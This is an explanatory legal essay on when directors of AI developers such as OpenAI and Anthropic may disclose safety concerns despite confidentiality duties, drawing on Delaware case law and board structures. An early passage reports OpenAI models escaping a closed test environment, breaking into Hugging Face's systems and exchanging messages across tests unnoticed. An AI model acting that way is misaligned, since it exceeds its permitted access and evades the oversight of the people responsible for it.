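# When directors of AI companies may disclose safety concerns despite their duty of confidentiality

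## AI company boards and the secrecy their members owe

A company's directors are the voting members of its board, which has legal authority over the company. They learn much that outsiders do not, and they generally have a legal duty to keep it confidential. At a company that builds advanced artificial intelligence, some of this information may concern the safety of people who have never dealt with the company. Company law, contracts, charity law and whistleblower statutes all affect when a director may disclose such information, but legislators and judges developed most of these rules with other industries in mind.

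Suppose a director of an AI developer reads in the papers for the next board meeting that an unreleased model gave testers with no training in biology a workable plan for making a dangerous pathogen. The company's safety staff want to warn the government. The chief executive wants to finish the safeguards first, and tells the board that an early warning would frighten customers and show rivals what the model can do. The board votes five to two to say nothing for now, with the director in the minority. The majority may be right, since access to the model is still restricted and publishing the result could help someone make a pathogen. But the director disagrees, and has to work out whether they may tell anyone outside the company.

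The example is invented, but events in 2026 came fairly close to it. On 21 July OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, an OpenAI team had seen software agents from separate tests exchanging messages as early as May but had not understood what this meant. The group could not establish whether the directors who oversee safety had heard about the earlier failures. Outsiders often cannot find out what directors have been told. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, quotes Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor at Loyola Law School, on how hard it is to judge a company's governance when the law requires it to publish so little.

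### What directors do, and for whom

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that a company's board picks the chief executive and oversees the leadership team, who in turn hire and manage everyone else. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) add that the board approves budgets, pay and stock options, and advises on long-term choices such as whether to sell the company. Most directors do this part-time and depend heavily on the information managers give them.

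A board acts as one body, by vote. Outside the meeting, a single director has no power to give staff orders, stop a launch or speak for the company. In the example, the majority's decision to stay silent is therefore the company's decision, and voting against it gives the dissenting director no authority to undo it.

Managers run the company from day to day and answer to the board. At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place decides whether a model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker explains. Employees work for the managers under contracts of employment. They have a salary to lose, but they are also covered by employment law, which contains many whistleblower protections. A director with no executive job usually has neither a boss nor an employment contract. Some chief executives are also directors, including Altman at OpenAI and Dario Amodei at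 Anthropic.

A board observer may attend meetings and read the board's papers but has no vote. Investors in young companies often insist on board seats to gain some control over a risky investment, and an observer seat is a weaker version of a board seat. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, got an observer seat in November 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and he returned, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Board Gives Microsoft ‘Non-Voting Observer’ Status* reports. An observer generally owes the company no fiduciary duty, so the obligation to keep its secrets comes from an agreement.

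Directors owe their organisation fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of care and loyalty. Care means reading the papers, asking for the information a sensible person would want, and giving each decision proper attention. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the organisation's benefit and avoiding deals or favours that serve the director, or anyone else, at its expense. Delaware law, which governs the boards of both OpenAI and Anthropic, also requires directors to make a good-faith effort to find out about serious risks. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a stockholder's case proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose board had no system for monitoring food safety before a listeria outbreak that killed three people. An AI company's directors might face a similar complaint if they never asked for test results.

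So the duties give the director reason to seek out the test result but restrict what the director can do with it. Directors also owe these duties to a fairly narrow group. Anthropic points out that ordinarily only stockholders can elect directors, remove them or sue them for breach of these duties. A member of the public harmed by a model may have other claims, but not one for breach of these duties.

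Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations. Directors of these for-profit companies must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company, and a stated public benefit. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), Anthropic's charter commits the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Public benefit status widens what directors may consider when they vote, but it does not entitle the public to see the board's papers. Anthropic concedes that the legal form does not make directors directly accountable to anyone but stockholders.

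### Where the secrecy comes from

Four bodies of rules could keep the test result inside the boardroom.

- Fiduciary duty forbids a director to reveal or misuse the company's non-public information, even if the director never signed anything.
- A contract or board policy can spell out which papers are secret and who may speak for the company, and can go on binding a director who has left.
- Legal privilege protects communications between the company and its lawyers, and because the privilege belongs to the company, one director cannot give it up alone.
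- Securities law forbids insiders to trade on important unpublished information or to tip off people who might, while trade-secret law lets a company sue over the disclosure of valuable information that it has taken care to keep secret.

These rules overlap, so a disclosure that one rule permits may still breach another. Whether it does depends largely on how much the director reveals. Saying only that a model failed a biology test reveals little that a competitor could use. If the board pack also contains the test method, a description of how the model works and a memo from the company's lawyers about its liability, forwarding the whole pack would raise trade-secret and privilege problems that the brief statement might avoid.

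A board observer's position is different. Zico Kolter is a director of OpenAI's nonprofit and attends the commercial board without a vote. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed to settle the state's review of its restructuring, entitles Kolter to everything the commercial directors regularly receive, and to anything else they receive on safety and security. It contains no term on what Kolter may do with that information. That would depend on any separate agreement with the company and on the duties Kolter owes as a director of the nonprofit.

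### Who might hear about it

The director could take the test result to four kinds of audience.

A director can most easily disclose safety concerns to colleagues, such as the other directors, the general counsel and perhaps the head of safety, because little or no confidential information leaves the company. However, a director still has no general permission to give board papers to staff.

The appointer is the investor, parent company or trust that put the director on the board. A director who has just lost a vote may want to tell the appointer about the concern, because it may well have the power to replace the directors who voted for silence. However, the appointer is legally separate from the company and has its own interests.

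A public authority might be a securities regulator, a state attorney general or an agency that evaluates AI models. Some contact with these authorities is arranged in advance. Under the California memorandum, members of the Mission and Strategy Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board make themselves available to the Attorney General's office twice a year, and senior people from the commercial company do so every quarter. However, OpenAI helps to set the agenda for those meetings, so a lone director is unlikely to use them to raise something that the majority wants to keep quiet.

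The last possible recipient is the public, reached through a journalist, an open letter or an online post. A regulator can keep the information confidential, at least for a time, but nobody can take it back once it is published. If the test result contains anything useful for making a pathogen, someone who wants to make one can read it too.

### Who appoints the directors

How far these audiences are really separate depends on who fills the seats, and the leading developers differ a lot on this.

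OpenAI has two boards, one for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one for the commercial company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time. Under the California memorandum, this power attaches to a special class of stock, which only the Foundation's board can decide to give up.

Nearly the same people sit on the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, every Foundation director took a seat on the Group board except Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release. OpenAI said this was to avoid "fragmented governance". In 2026 the Foundation added two directors to both boards, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial company BNY. Delaware had required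 at least two Foundation directors to be off the Group board within a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation made Paul Christiano a director, a member of the Safety and Security Committee and a non-voting observer of the Group board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and was later among the first trustees of the trust that elects directors at Anthropic. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models, where he is to recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. He may thus read OpenAI's most sensitive safety papers while advising an agency that a worried director might want to tell. The recusal determines which files he handles at the agency, but does not by itself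 determine what he could tell it about OpenAI.

Telling the appointer makes little sense for a Group director at OpenAI, because most of the Foundation's directors were present for the vote and the two who had no vote are entitled to attend as observers. The memorandum requires people who sit on both boards to take yearly training on the duties they owe to each. This suggests that the Attorney General saw the difficulty, but training does not give a director anyone new to tell.

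Anthropic has a single board with seven seats. The company listed its shares in November 2026 and announced the closing of the offering on the 20th (Anthropic, 2026). According to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the offering, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. Stokel-Walker puts that majority at four of the seven. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

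The trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. In late October 2026 it had four: Neil Buddy Shah, a global health executive, who is the chair; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve; and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). They advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, particularly on AI's risks, so management may already tell them some of what the board knows. The trust's shares also give it a right to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business, but a bad test result is not, on its face, such an action. A director who told the trustees about a bad result would be telling people who are not on the board and may not have heard of it.

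Anthropic's board had six directors and one empty seat on 7 October, before the listing, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trust's directors were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat had been empty since a resignation in May. The preferred stockholders had elected the other three, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi. Six directors can split evenly, and under the charter then in force the chief executive broke ties. Later that month, Liddell and Narasimhan made up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, so a worrying test result would presumably reach them early.

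The trust may not have the final word either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust. A director might consider telling the trustees about a safety concern because they can change who sits on the board, but people inside the company may be able to override the trustees.

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which also build advanced models, have ordinary listed-company boards. Stockholders elect the directors, and no charity or trust holds seats to protect a mission. Founders have great influence at Alphabet and Meta because they hold shares with ten votes each. A typical independent director of these companies has no single appointer to confide in, since many stockholders elect each director and telling all of them amounts to telling the public. Microsoft is a Washington State corporation,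 so its directors look first to that state's law rather than Delaware's.

No single rule determines when a director may disclose information like the test result despite the duty of confidentiality. The answer depends on who would receive the information, exactly what the director would reveal, and which jurisdiction's law applies.

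## What the duty of confidentiality covers and what a breach costs

Delaware has no statute that lists what a director must keep secret. The duty comes from judges, mostly on the Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, who treat it as part of the duty of loyalty. *The Rights and Duties of Blockholder Directors* (Laster and Zeberkiewicz, 2014) traces it to *Henshaw v. American Cement* (1969). Henshaw, a director who owned about 15% of the stock, wanted to inspect the company's records. The company was suing some of its other directors, and Henshaw proposed to have one of them help with the inspection. The court still refused to make him sign a confidentiality agreement, because a director already owes the company confidentiality and the company can sue one who breaches it. But it forbade him to give the records to the defendants in the company's lawsuit.

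The scope of the duty is much less clear. In *Holdgreiwe v. Nostalgia Network* (1993), discussed in California Corporate & Securities Law's *Must Designated Directors Keep A Secret?*, Chancellor William Allen wrote that a director may use confidential information only for discussion and action by the board or its committees. Taken literally, that would stop the director in the biology example from telling anyone outside the board. The law firm Jackson Walker (2016) gives a narrower rule, under which a director may not use confidential information, or pass it to third parties, for personal gain unless the other directors authorise it. A director who warned a government agency about the pathogen test without gaining personally would break Allen's rule but perhaps not Jackson Walker's.

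No well-known Delaware decision applies either version to a safety warning. An article on JD Supra says that the courts have not clearly settled the scope of the duty or even what counts as confidential information, and suggests that companies address this with policies and contracts. Information probably does not have to be commercially valuable to be confidential. Potter Anderson's *Triton Constr. Co., Inc. v. E. Shore Elec. Servs., Inc* (2009) summarises a case in which an employee owed fiduciary duties because of secret information that did not amount to a trade secret. By the same reasoning, a bad test result could be confidential even if no competitor could use it.

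### Profiting from company information

*Brophy v. Cities Service* (1949) is about trading on secrets rather than revealing them. Thomas Kennedy was confidential secretary to a director who was also an officer of Cities Service. The complaint alleged that Kennedy knew in advance when the company planned to buy large amounts of its own stock on the open market, bought shares first, and sold them after the company's purchases had pushed up the price.

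Kennedy asked the court to dismiss the claim because the company had not shown any loss. Chancellor Harrington refused. In his view, an employee who learns secrets on the job is in a position of trust and must hand over any profit from abusing it, even if the employer lost nothing. The ruling only let the claim go ahead, so it did not decide whether Kennedy had done what the complaint alleged.

Delaware's Supreme Court later confirmed that companies can recover gains of this kind, as Potter Anderson (2014) reports. Another law firm, Morris James, says recovery was later limited to defendants who owe fiduciary duties, which access to confidential information does not create. Directors always owe these duties, so the limit doesn't help them. A director who sold shares before revealing a dangerous test result could have to give up the profit, even if the warning was justified.

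*Brophy* is less helpful when a director gains nothing from a disclosure. But Harrington relied on a general rule that forbids a fiduciary to use confidential information in competition with the person it came from or to that person's injury, unless the information is generally known. Under that wording, a disclosure that injures the company could be a breach even if the director does not profit from it.

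### Leaking to win a boardroom dispute

*Shocking Technologies v. Michael* is much closer to the case of a worried director. Shocking was a young Californian company, incorporated in Delaware, developing materials that protect electronics from static discharge. It had revenue of less than $300,000 in 2011 and was running out of cash. Simon Michael sat on its board for a group of investors who had provided about 60% of its capital but could choose only one of six directors. He thought that the chief executive, Lex Kosowsky, had too much control over the board and wanted too much pay. In August 2011 Kosowsky asked for 1.25 million stock options, twice the previous year's award.

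*Shocking Technologies, Inc. v. Michael* (Noble, 2012) recounts that Michael decided to use the cash shortage as leverage. Another company, Littelfuse, held warrants to buy $3 million of Shocking's stock until 5 December 2011. Michael urged Paul Dickinson of Littelfuse to hold out for better terms, possibly including a board seat. He also told Dickinson that no other investor was likely to come forward, which he knew from serving on the board. Shocking's lawyer had already warned him not to talk separately with its strategic investors.

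The plan failed. Littelfuse exercised the warrants on time, and in April 2012 it invested another $10 million and got the right to choose a director. Shocking sued Michael anyway.

Vice Chancellor Noble found that Michael had been disloyal because he had tried to deprive the company of money it needed to survive and had given confidential information to someone on the other side of a negotiation. Michael said he was trying to improve how the company was run. Noble thought his motives were mixed, but added that even wholly altruistic ones might not have excused him, because the likely harm to Shocking was so serious. Good intentions may therefore not protect a director who goes public about a dangerous model, if the disclosure foreseeably does the company great harm.

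Other parts of the opinion are more helpful to dissenters. Michael had also called a special stockholders' meeting and attacked the management there, mostly arguing that Kosowsky dominated the board. Dickinson was unconvinced by the details but disliked the infighting. After the meeting, Littelfuse dropped a further investment of perhaps $10–15 million that it had been considering. The open criticism probably cost Shocking more than the leak did, yet Noble treated it as legitimate debate. He wrote that a dissenting director has considerable freedom to challenge the majority and to share concerns with other stockholders, but that disagreement inside the company will not generally justify releasing confidential information.

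The case's reach is debatable. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains A Director's Duty Of Loyalty* points out that the leaked information was not about any wrongdoing, which limits the decision as a precedent. Michael also told a counterparty about his own company's weak bargaining position. If a director told a public health agency about the pathogen test, the agency would have no financial interest in the company's troubles.

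The Court of Chancery also vacated the decision on 29 May 2015 under Rule 60, according to an update to the Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *No damages proven for breach of fiduciary duty by director* (2012). The blog calls this step unusual but does not explain why the court took it. A vacated decision has no legal force, so this one should not be listed as binding authority, though discussions of directors' confidentiality sometimes still list it that way. It remains useful as a careful judge's reasoning on a question that few courts have faced. The principle that loyalty includes confidentiality does not depend on it, since the older cases *Henshaw* and *Holdgreiwe* support the same principle.

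### What the duty leaves a director free to say

The rule that Harrington used makes an exception for matters of general knowledge, so a director can discuss a published safety report, a court filing or a widely reported incident. But a director who confirms a rumour, such as a newspaper report that a model may have failed a biology test, tells the public something new.

Directors may also express opinions, such as that AI development is moving too fast or that their own company should publish more about its models. An opinion becomes a problem when it reveals the confidential facts behind it. A director who writes "I voted against this release" discloses a board vote, and one who writes "I have seen things that frighten me" tells readers that the board papers contain something frightening.

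The board can authorise a disclosure, because the secret belongs to the company and the board acts for the company. Executives routinely rely on this authorisation to brief journalists and regulators lawfully.

A subpoena or court order can compel a director to give evidence despite the duty of confidentiality. The company may still object, for example because the documents are privileged, and the director would ordinarily need to give it the chance to do so. A director does not have to accept a regulator's informal invitation to talk. A law that requires the company to report safety incidents does not necessarily authorise each director to file their own report.

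### Reports of crime

Suppose the chief executive in the biology example had also written to a federal agency that no model could help anyone make a pathogen. Knowingly making a materially false statement to the federal government is a crime. The director would then know of a probable crime as well as a dangerous result, and the argument for telling someone outside the company would be much stronger.

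Laster and Zeberkiewicz consider a director who learns of possible crime at the company and feels compelled to contact law enforcement. They describe reporting it as a way to protect the corporation, so the duty of loyalty might require it. Laster is a Delaware judge, which gives the view some weight, but he expressed it in an article, not a ruling. He and Zeberkiewicz use the example to explain why directors have good grounds to refuse confidentiality agreements, since a contract with no exception for crime could forbid what a director's duty requires. They suggest that the company instead ask directors to confirm that they understand the duty of confidentiality, and tell them which information it considers sensitive and why.

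The best-known general statement of the exception comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of someone else, the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006) forbids an agent to communicate the principal's confidential information for the agent's own purposes or those of a third party. Under the official comment on this rule, however, an agent may reveal confidential information to protect a superior interest of the agent or of someone else. The comment's main example is telling law enforcement that the principal is committing or about to commit a crime. The comment also allows an agent to warn a private person whom the principal's illegal conduct is harming or will harm.

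This fits a worried director well, but it applies only by analogy. The Restatement defines an agent as someone who acts subject to the principal's control. A director does not take orders from the company or its stockholders, and Delaware law expects each director to exercise independent judgment. Courts also do not have to follow the Restatement, though they often do, because it is a summary of the law by a private body of lawyers and judges. Still, the analogy is reasonable, since it would be odd if an employee who must obey the company could report its crimes but a director, whose job is to oversee the company, could not.

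Much of what worries people about advanced AI may be legal. For example, it is not necessarily a crime to build a model that can help with a pathogen and keep quiet about it while the safeguards are unfinished. The phrase "superior interest" might be wide enough to cover a grave danger to the public that involves no crime, but a director who relied on it would be asking a court to extend the rule from agents to directors and from crimes to dangers. It would be unwise to do that without legal advice, or to assume that the court would refuse.

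### Permission in advance

Because the company owns the secret, it can authorize directors in advance to reveal certain things to certain people. The Restatement is again a useful model. Under it, a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be a breach, either a specific act or acts of a specified type that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. To obtain this consent, the agent must act in good faith and disclose the material facts.

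A carve-out, meaning a written exception to a confidentiality rule, works best if it is specific. For example, an AI company might let any director tell a named government body about a test result that crosses a danger threshold in the company's own safety policy, provided that the director first informs the chair and leaves out technical instructions. A clause that let directors disclose anything they thought was in the public interest would cause disputes about what the company had agreed to.

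It also matters where the company puts the exception:

- A board policy is easy to adopt, but the majority that adopted it can usually repeal it at the next meeting, possibly because of the very concern that a director wants to report.
- An appointment letter is a contract with the director, so the company cannot normally change it alone. It may cover only that one director.
- Bylaws apply to the whole board, and stockholders can amend them. At many companies the board can amend them too.
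- The charter is the hardest to change, since an amendment ordinarily needs both a board resolution and a stockholder vote.

Even a good carve-out may not bind a supplier or customer whose own secrets appear in the papers, and it does not waive legal privilege unless it is written to do so. It also probably would not protect a director who used it in bad faith, such as to help a competitor.

If there is no carve-out, somebody has to decide whether to keep the information secret, and that person may have a reason to hide it. Simon (2016) discusses this problem for lawyers in *Duties to Organizational Clients*, using the example of Ossias, a lawyer at California's insurance department whose disclosure plainly hurt the incumbent commissioner. Simon argues that harm to the commissioner did not show harm to the client, which was the organisation, and that the commissioner's large conflict of interest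 cast doubt on his authority to insist on secrecy. The same could be true of a chief executive who has made a false statement and wants the board to stay silent about it. The argument is much less persuasive against the five directors who outvoted the minority in the biology example, because they might have had no conflict of interest and simply judged the risk differently.

### How much a director can reveal

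The easiest disclosure to defend is a general warning about AI. Paul Christiano published one on 9 September 2026 as he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the next year, and 15% over three years. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

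These are strong words from a director, but Christiano presented the numbers as his own beliefs and supported his argument without relying on board papers. He used public material: OpenAI's published prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, a post by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and evidence from recent incidents. He also asked the world to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

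Giving new estimates later would be harder. If Christiano raised the one-year estimate from 4% to 20% a week after a meeting of the Safety and Security Committee, readers would suspect that the committee had seen something alarming. He could still explain the change publicly, but only by giving his real reasons. Updating the estimate on the same date each year might also help, since readers could then infer nothing from the timing.

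Helen Toner's paper of October 2023, *Decoding Intentions*, was more pointed. Toner was then on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The paper, which she wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels, examined how governments and companies can make their promises credible by doing things that would leave them worse off if they broke their word. It compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, which it credited with holding back its Claude model to avoid the sort of rush that the release of ChatGPT seemed to have set off.

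Sam Altman objected to the paper. According to the New York Times, he told colleagues that criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight, and he was concerned because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. But the paper is a weak example of a breach of confidentiality, because its passages about OpenAI discussed products and documents that were already public. Noble's treatment of the stockholders' meeting also suggests that criticism can be lawful even when it costs the company money. Altman's annoyance is still understandable, and the paper may have been a poor way for a director to influence OpenAI. A director might reasonably decide that such a paper would do more harm than good.

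The duty clearly covers the unreleased test result, because the director knows about it only from the board papers and the company has chosen not to publish it. If the director posts it online after losing the vote, the company can point to Noble's remark that internal disagreement does not generally allow a dissenter to release confidential information. The director could answer that the disclosure was meant to protect the public, that the recipient was not negotiating with the company, and that a public benefit corporation's interests are wider than its revenue. These arguments are stronger if the director told only an agency that could keep the result secret, and told it no more than it needed. No court has tested them on facts like these, so treating them as a safe harbour would be a mistake. Statutes that protect or immunise certain reports may change the answer.

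Legal advice is even harder to disclose. Laster and Zeberkiewicz explain that a company generally cannot use privilege to withhold from a director advice the board received during that director's term, because the directors count as joint clients of the company's lawyer. But the right to read the advice does not include a right to publish it. Privilege does not cover the underlying facts. A memo about liability for the biology test is privileged, but the test result does not become privileged because the memo mentions it. If managers used the lawyers to help commit a crime or fraud, a court can hold that the privilege does not apply, but a director cannot safely make that decision alone.

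A director in this position needs a personal lawyer, because the company's general counsel represents the company and may have to advise it to sue the director. Laster and Zeberkiewicz found no clear Delaware case on whether directors have a right to consult their own lawyer. They think directors generally do, based on the statute and on older cases that let directors use advisers to inspect company records.

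Publishing technical details that would help an attacker is the hardest disclosure to justify. The test questions, the model's answers and the method for getting past its safeguards might all be trade secrets, and releasing them could cause the harm the director hoped to prevent. They would also add little to a public warning, because readers can understand that a model gives dangerous instructions without seeing those instructions. An agency's specialists might need some of these details to check the claim, but the director would do better to offer a short description first and ask how to send the rest securely.

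### What a breach can cost

The company could ask a court for an injunction ordering the director to stop disclosing confidential information and return documents. An injunction works best before any of the information is public, though a court can still forbid further disclosures afterwards.

To recover damages, a company must prove that the disclosure caused it a loss. Shocking tried to show that Michael's leak had led Littelfuse to invest less and on harsher terms. Noble was not persuaded, since Littelfuse could have worked out Shocking's position by April 2012. He also refused to make Michael pay Shocking's legal fees, partly because a majority could use the threat of such fees to intimidate an awkward director into silence. Michael had to pay only court costs. An AI company might find it easier to prove a loss if a large customer cancelled a contract the day after a director's post.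 It would still have to separate the effect of the disclosure from the effect of the dangerous model, which customers might have learned about anyway.

A less dramatic penalty is to cut the director off from information. Directors have very broad rights to see company records, and Laster and Zeberkiewicz stress that managers cannot simply choose which directors get the board papers. But a board may give sensitive work to a committee that excludes the suspected leaker, and Delaware courts have accepted this where a director had a direct conflict of interest. Laster and Zeberkiewicz consider the limits of this power largely unexplored, particularly when a committee contains everyone except one dissenter. The company can also withhold legal advice more easily once it and the director are openly in dispute. The director might keep a vote but stop hearing about the safety problems that prompted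 the disclosure.

Whoever elects a director, such as the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, usually has the power to remove them. A Delaware company's other directors ordinarily cannot vote a colleague out. The Court of Chancery can also remove a director, but only if a court has already convicted the director of a related felony or found the director disloyal in an earlier judgment. The Court of Chancery must also find that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm.

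Delaware lets a company's charter exempt directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, but not for breaches of the duty of loyalty or acts in bad faith. This exemption is called exculpation. Since confidentiality is part of the duty of loyalty, a director who leaks confidential information probably cannot rely on exculpation and may be personally liable for damages.

Indemnification means that the company covers a director's legal costs and sometimes other losses. Delaware allows it only if the director acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct was in the company's interests, or at least not opposed to them. If the company itself sues the director, it may cover the director's expenses but not a judgment. If the court finds the director liable, the company needs the court's approval to cover even the expenses. A director who wins is entitled to have the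 company pay for the defence.

The most valuable protection may be advancement, under which the company pays the director's legal bills during the case. The director must promise to repay the money if indemnification turns out not to be available. Delaware permits advancement to sitting directors but does not require it, so a director's right to it depends on the bylaws or a separate agreement. If either makes advancement mandatory, a company that sues its director may have to pay the director's legal bills as well as its own. That obligation may not cover claims under a purely personal contract, such as a separate confidentiality agreement.

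Insurance can cover some losses that the company may not indemnify. But many directors' policies exclude claims that the company brings against its own directors, the kind of claim a leak would provoke. A director considering a disclosure should first read the policy and the advancement terms, without asking the company's lawyers to explain them.

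## Nominee directors and what they may tell their appointer

A nominee director is a director whom a particular investor, parent company or trust has put on the board. Nominating someone ordinarily means only proposing them, but legally, it matters more whether the appointer can fill the seat. An investor who nominates a candidate for election leaves the decision to the stockholders as a whole, while an investor with a right to designate a director makes the choice itself. That right can come from a contract with the company, a special class of shares that elects its own directors, or owning enough votes to win. In Delaware, this difference can determine whether the director in the biology example may tell the appointer about the test result.

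Directors owe their fiduciary duties to the company, regardless of who appointed them. Dearlove and Barrett, two Delaware lawyers writing in 2011, cite a 1987 case, *Phillips v. Insituform*, in which the Court of Chancery recognised no special duty to the class of stockholders that elects a director. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), Delaware's Supreme Court held that sitting on two boards does not reduce the loyalty a director owes to either company. Signal, UOP's majority stockholder, had six people on UOP's thirteen-member board. Two of them used UOP's own information to work out that buying the rest of the company would be a good investment for Signal at any price up to $24 a share. They never showed the study to the full UOP board, and Signal paid $21 a share.

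An appointer therefore cannot tell its nominee how to vote, and it has no automatic right to see the board papers. It may see them only if the company has consented, expressly or by implication.

### When Delaware lets a nominee share

Jason Kalisman, the plaintiff in *Kalisman v. Friedman*, was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and had helped found its largest common stockholder, OTK Associates, which held about 13.9%. In March 2013 OTK announced that it would nominate its own candidates for the board. The other directors then worked in secret on a deal to transfer a Miami Beach hotel and another business to companies controlled by one of them, Ronald Burkle. Days before the board voted on the deal, the company's lawyer told Kalisman that no transaction was under consideration. Kalisman received hundreds of pages of documents the day before the meeting, voted against the deal and sued. The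 company then claimed legal privilege against him.

In *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al*, Laster (2013) applied the usual rule that a director may see the board's legal advice, but only up to 30 March 2013. On that date the other directors openly formed a subcommittee without Kalisman, which made it clear that the two sides were opponents.

The directors also argued that Kalisman would use the material to hurt the company. Laster replied that fear of misuse alone does not justify withholding information, because the company can sue a director who misuses it. Concrete evidence might change the result. An AI company's board would face the same objection if it withheld safety papers from a nominee because it suspected the nominee would talk to the appointer.

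Finally, the directors objected that Kalisman would share privileged material with OTK. Laster wrote that a stockholder is generally entitled to the same information as its designee if everyone understands that the designee acts as its representative. But he did not have to apply this rule, since Kalisman had promised not to share the material. Lawyers often cite the case for the rule, but Laster decided only what Kalisman himself could see.

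The rule came from earlier cases, including *Moore Business Forms v. Cordant* (1996). Moore had a contractual right to appoint a director to Cordant's board, but the other directors shut its appointee out of meetings about buying back Moore's shares. The court gave Moore the information its director should have received. A company that grants an investor a board seat can expect the director to talk to the investor, so it has no reasonable expectation of keeping board information from that investor. Delaware judges describe such an investor as inside the "circle of confidentiality", the group who may share a company's private information without breaching confidentiality.

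An appointer can also be entitled to a company's confidential information because its nominee helps to run the appointer. In *Hyde Park v. FairXchange* (2023), Ira Weiss sat on a company's board while managing two venture capital funds that had invested in it. Laster, who also decided this case, reasoned that Weiss had only one brain, so he could not avoid sharing what he knew with the funds. In *Kortum v. Webasto Sunroofs* (2000), the court said that a director who was also a fiduciary of a 50% owner had a duty to pass information to that owner, unless the two roles conflicted. A director in that position can therefore commit a breach by staying silent.

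Most of these cases were disputes over access to documents, not suits against a director for disclosing information. They are good evidence that a nominee may share information with the appointer, but a court might not excuse every disclosure. Davies' *Governance Insights 2024* (2024) quotes a warning from *Hyde Park* that nominees "use and share information at their own risk" and can be liable if the purpose is improper. In *Schoon v. Troy* (2006), for example, the court refused to let a nominee inspect company records because he wanted them to help his appointer sell its shares. Dearlove and Barrett add that a court may restrict the information that reaches an appointer that competes with the company.

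*Holdgreiwe*, the 1993 case with the strict rule that board information is only for the board, is harder to reconcile with the later, more generous cases. According to Dearlove and Barrett, the court found that a designated director had breached his obligations by giving confidential information to an affiliate of the stockholder that designated him. Although the recipient was not the appointer itself, a careful nominee would still speak only to the appointer, and not to its sister companies or other investments.

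### Icahn's funds and the Illumina board

*Icahn Partners v. deSouza* (2024) shows a limit on whom a nominee director may share confidential information with. Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing equipment, bought the cancer-testing company GRAIL in August 2021 while European regulators were still reviewing the purchase, and the European Commission later fined it €432 million. In 2023, three funds controlled by the investor Carl Icahn bought about 1.4% of Illumina's stock and proposed three candidates for the board. Stockholders elected one of them, Andrew Teno, who worked for another Icahn company.

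Teno gave Icahn and his affiliates confidential and privileged board information, and Icahn's funds used it to write a complaint against nine current and former directors. Illumina asked the court to strike the passages based on that information.

Fioravanti (2024), in *Icahn Partners LP et al. v. Francis deSouza et al*, accepted that Teno was entitled to read the material. The dispute was about whether he could hand it on. After going through three decades of cases, Fioravanti found two situations in which a director may share confidential information with a stockholder:

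- The stockholder designated the director, under a contract or through its own voting power.
- The director controls the stockholder or is one of its fiduciaries.

Icahn's funds had no contractual right to a board seat, and they held less than 2% of the stock, so Teno needed other stockholders' votes to be elected. The funds did not claim that Teno had any influence over them. He was an ordinary employee of a related company, and they cited no case in which such a job created duties that overrode a director's duty to the company. They argued that *Hyde Park* had expanded the situations in which a director may share information, but Fioravanti read that decision as restating existing law. He left open whether sharing might be allowed in other situations.

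Teno's own promises made his position worse. He had agreed to follow Illumina's code of conduct, which barred him from sharing confidential information except as required for the proper performance of his duties. He had also signed a questionnaire accepting the company's confidentiality policies, both for himself and for whoever had nominated him. Teno said he had mentioned to another director at a board dinner that he told Icahn "the important stuff", and that the director had not objected. Fioravanti was not persuaded, partly because Illumina added confidentiality notices to its board website shortly afterwards.

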